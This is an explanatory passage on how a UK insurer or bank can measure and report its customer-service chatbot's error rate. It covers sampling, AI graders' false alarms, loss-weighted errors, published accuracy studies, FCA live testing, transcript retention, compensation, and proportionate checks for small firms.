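These bounds hold only if the tests are independent and representative of what customers ask. A developer might reach 3,000 tests by writing ten versions of each of 300 questions. If the chatbot always gets all ten versions of a question right or all ten wrong, the insurer has in effect run only 300 tests. The upper bound is then about 1%, or 20,000 wrong answers a year.

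Even a random sample can miss a serious error on a rare topic. If 400 of the 2 million chats contain the wrong answer about empty houses, a random sample of 3,000 will include none of them about 55% of the time. The insurer should use a random sample to estimate its overall error rate, and separately test every exclusion that could cost a customer a lot of money.

### When software marks the answers

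Staff cannot read 2 million chats, so a firm will probably use another AI model to grade them. That grader will make mistakes too. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct answers it does not flag.

Suppose the grader flags 1.5% of the insurer's chats, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. It flags 80% of the wrong answers and also 1% of the correct ones. If p is the true error rate, then:

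0.015 = 0.80p + 0.01(1 − p)

Rearranging gives p = (0.015 − 0.01) / 0.79, or about 0.63%, so the true error rate is less than half the rate at which the grader flags errors.

In 2 million chats, this means about 12,700 wrong answers. The grader flags 10,100 of them and misses 2,500. It also flags 19,900 correct answers, so about two-thirds of its 30,000 flags are false. An insurer that paid compensation for every flagged answer would pay many people it had not misled, and would pay nothing to 2,500 people it had misled.

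The estimate is very sensitive to specificity. If the true specificity were 98.5%, false alarms alone would account for every flag, and the estimated error rate would be zero. If it were 99.5%, the estimated error rate would be 1.26%, or about 25,000 wrong answers. Staff would have to check roughly 1,500 correct answers to narrow the specificity to that range, and about 9,500 to narrow it to within 0.2 percentage points.

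Having staff read random samples of both the flagged and unflagged answers is often simpler. If about a third of the flagged answers they read are wrong, the insurer can estimate that the flagged pile contains around 10,000 errors. If they also read 3,000 unflagged answers, they should find about four errors that the grader missed. This takes more staff time, but the insurer no longer has to assume that the grader works as well on real customers as it did in development.

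A grader that uses the same model as the chatbot deserves extra suspicion because it may misread the same sentence in the same way. Omissions are also likely to be harder to detect than invented facts. For example, "Your policy covers burst pipes" looks correct unless the grader's input includes both the 30-day exclusion and the customer's plan to go away.

### Weighting errors by the size of the loss

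Counting every error equally can lead a firm to fix the wrong things. For example, an insurer's chatbot might give 3,000 wrong answers in 2 million chats, an error rate of 0.15%.

| Topic | Wrong answers | Share that cause a loss | Average loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone line opening hours | 2,000 | 50% | £2 | £2,000 |
| Cancellation fee | 600 | 50% | £25 | £7,500 |
| Cover for an empty house | 400 | 1% | £8,000 | £32,000 |

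If the insurer corrected only the answer about opening hours, it could report two-thirds fewer errors, but customers' losses would fall by only 5%. Correcting the answer about empty houses would remove 13% of the errors and 77% of the losses.

This weighting is consistent with how some in the industry read the FCA's examples. Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone, quoted in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, thinks controls are particularly important where AI informs decisions that could significantly affect customers' finances.

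Weighting errors by financial loss doesn't fully capture the harm they cause. A £25 fee may matter more to someone who has £40 until payday than a £200 fee does to a wealthy customer, and a wrong answer about funeral costs can cause distress without any financial loss. To account for this, the insurer can report results for vulnerable customers alongside the total losses. It should use the weights only to decide what to test and fix first, not to refuse compensation for small losses.

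### Published error rates

Banks do not usually publish their chatbots' error rates, so outsiders have to rely on tests of other systems. Those tests suggest that retrieving documents before answering reduces errors but does not eliminate them. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that work this way, and found that they gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of questions.

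In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, a serious sourcing problem in 31%, and a major accuracy problem in 20%.

Salesforce researchers tested AI agents on sales and customer-service tasks in *CRMArena-Pro* (2025). The best agents completed about 58% of tasks when the first message contained everything they needed, but only about 35% when they had to ask for missing information. An insurer that tests its chatbot only with complete, one-message questions may therefore get a much better result than its customers do.

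Models have improved considerably since these researchers collected their data, so a well-built chatbot in late 2026 should do better. Which? scored the accuracy of general-purpose tools more recently, in 2026, but those tools were not limited to one firm's approved documents.

The figures also measure different things, including false statements, journalistic problems and unfinished tasks. A bank could describe the same chatbot as 99% accurate if it counted only invented facts as errors, or 94% accurate if it also counted missing conditions. It should write down what counts as an error before testing, because otherwise it may be tempted to choose the definition that gives the best score.

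### AI Live Testing and the joint survey

The FCA is also helping some firms test AI on real customers. In its plans for AI Live Testing, the FCA (2025) described two groups of about five to ten firms each and promised to publish an evaluation. The FCA's technical partner is Advai, a British company that tests AI systems.

The first group looked at how to evaluate AI, monitor it in use and manage its risks, according to Credit Connect's *FCA launches new AI testing initiative*. Its projects included financial advice, help with debt and complaint handling. The second group includes Barclays, Experian, Lloyds and UBS. FX News Group's *Barclays, Experian, Lloyds, and UBS chosen by FCA to live test AI* reports that its projects include payments by AI agents and targeted support for investments.

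The targeted support project could be especially useful, because a firm must check that each customer belongs to the right group before making a suggestion. The second group of firms started testing in April 2026 and is due to finish by the end of the year, with an evaluation report in the first quarter of 2027 (Mortgage Solutions' *FCA to assess good and bad use of AI* (2026)). The report could show other firms what the FCA accepts as good evidence. It will be less useful for estimating how often chatbots mislead people, since a few firms that volunteered for supervision are probably more careful than average.

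The FCA and the Bank of England also survey firms about their use of AI. In their November 2024 survey, 75% of firms already used AI and 46% described their understanding of the technology as partial, according to Latham & Watkins' *Regulators Publish Third UK Financial Services Artificial Intelligence Survey*. EconoTimes reported that the regulators planned to publish a new survey in the week of 26 October 2026.

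Surveys like these can show how many firms use AI, but they rely on firms' descriptions of themselves. A bank might believe it understands its chatbot and still be unable to say which version answered a customer in March. Supervisors would learn more by choosing ten complaints at random and asking for the complete record of each chat.

### Privacy and how long to keep transcripts

Transcripts are valuable evidence because they are detailed, but that detail also makes them intrusive. Customers may tell a chatbot about an illness, a divorce or a gambling debt. UK data protection law does not allow a firm to keep personal data for longer than it needs, so a firm cannot justify keeping every chat forever just because it might be useful one day.

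Kennedys' *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK* explains that a firm must carry out a data protection impact assessment if its AI processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The firm must also be able to prove what it tells customers about how it uses their data. For example, a bank that promises to delete chats after 12 months cannot keep them for six years in case someone complains.

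Deleting transcripts too early could leave customers unable to prove their case. They can normally go to the Financial Ombudsman Service within six years of the event, or within three years of when they should have realised they had reason to complain, if that is later. Six years therefore seems a sensible minimum for keeping chats about charges, insurance cover or investments. The bank could delete chats about opening hours after a few months.

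While a bank keeps the chats, it can protect privacy by storing customers' names and account numbers separately and limiting who can reconnect them to the chats. Removing sensitive details is riskier. If the bank deletes a customer's statement that her husband has just died, it also deletes the evidence that it knew she might be vulnerable.

### Good controls do not cancel a customer's loss

Even if the insurer keeps every record in the table and its tests show that 99.95% of answers are correct, the chatbot still misleads about 1,000 customers in 2 million chats, including the woman with the burst pipe. The records and test results may protect the insurer from a negligence claim and its managers from punishment, and might reduce a fine. But the answer she received was still misleading, and her transcript is far more relevant to her complaint than the overall accuracy rate.

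A low error rate is a good reason to compensate people, because the firm can afford it. If each chat saves the insurer £3 compared with a phone call, 2 million chats save £6 million a year. The £41,500 of losses in the earlier example is less than 1% of that. The insurer receives the savings from using a chatbot, so it seems fair for it to pay for the errors too.

Test results also go out of date. If the insurer ran its 3,000 tests in January and the supplier replaced the model in March, the results are weak evidence about an answer the chatbot gave in April. The same is true if the insurer has since changed the policy wording or launched a new product. Rerunning all the tests could be slow, since marking 3,000 answers by hand at two minutes each takes 100 hours.

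A reasonable compromise is to run a few hundred questions on topics where mistakes are expensive after every change, and the full set only after major ones. If the chatbot answers 300 of these questions without an error, the insurer can be fairly confident that its error rate on those topics is below 1%. The insurer should also keep reading live chats, because a supplier may change the model without telling anyone. A disclaimer costs much less than these checks but doesn't show that the chatbot works.

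### What a small firm can do

Financial Institutions News describes findings in which the FCA expected all firms to deliver good outcomes but wanted governance, monitoring and testing to be proportionate to a firm's size. A credit union with 3,000 members cannot run the same programme as a national insurer, and the FCA does not expect it to.

The credit union's best option is probably to limit what its chatbot can do. The credit union could approve 40 common questions, have the chatbot answer them from short texts that staff have checked, and send everything else to a person. Testing each question in five wordings would take 200 chats. One page could record the approved topics, the person responsible and the date of every change.

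Statistics would help it less than they help the insurer. A perfect score in 200 independent tests gives an upper bound of about 1.5% on the error rate, which still allows up to 60 wrong answers a year if members have 4,000 chats. But if 800 of those chats concern loans, savings or charges, staff can read every one. That is about 15 a week, or half an hour's work at two minutes each.

To catch model changes its supplier does not announce, the credit union can run the 40 questions automatically every Monday and have someone look at any answer that has changed. When staff find a mistake, they can phone the member that week, possibly before she has acted on the wrong answer. If the credit union cannot spare the time, it should not let its chatbot answer questions about money.
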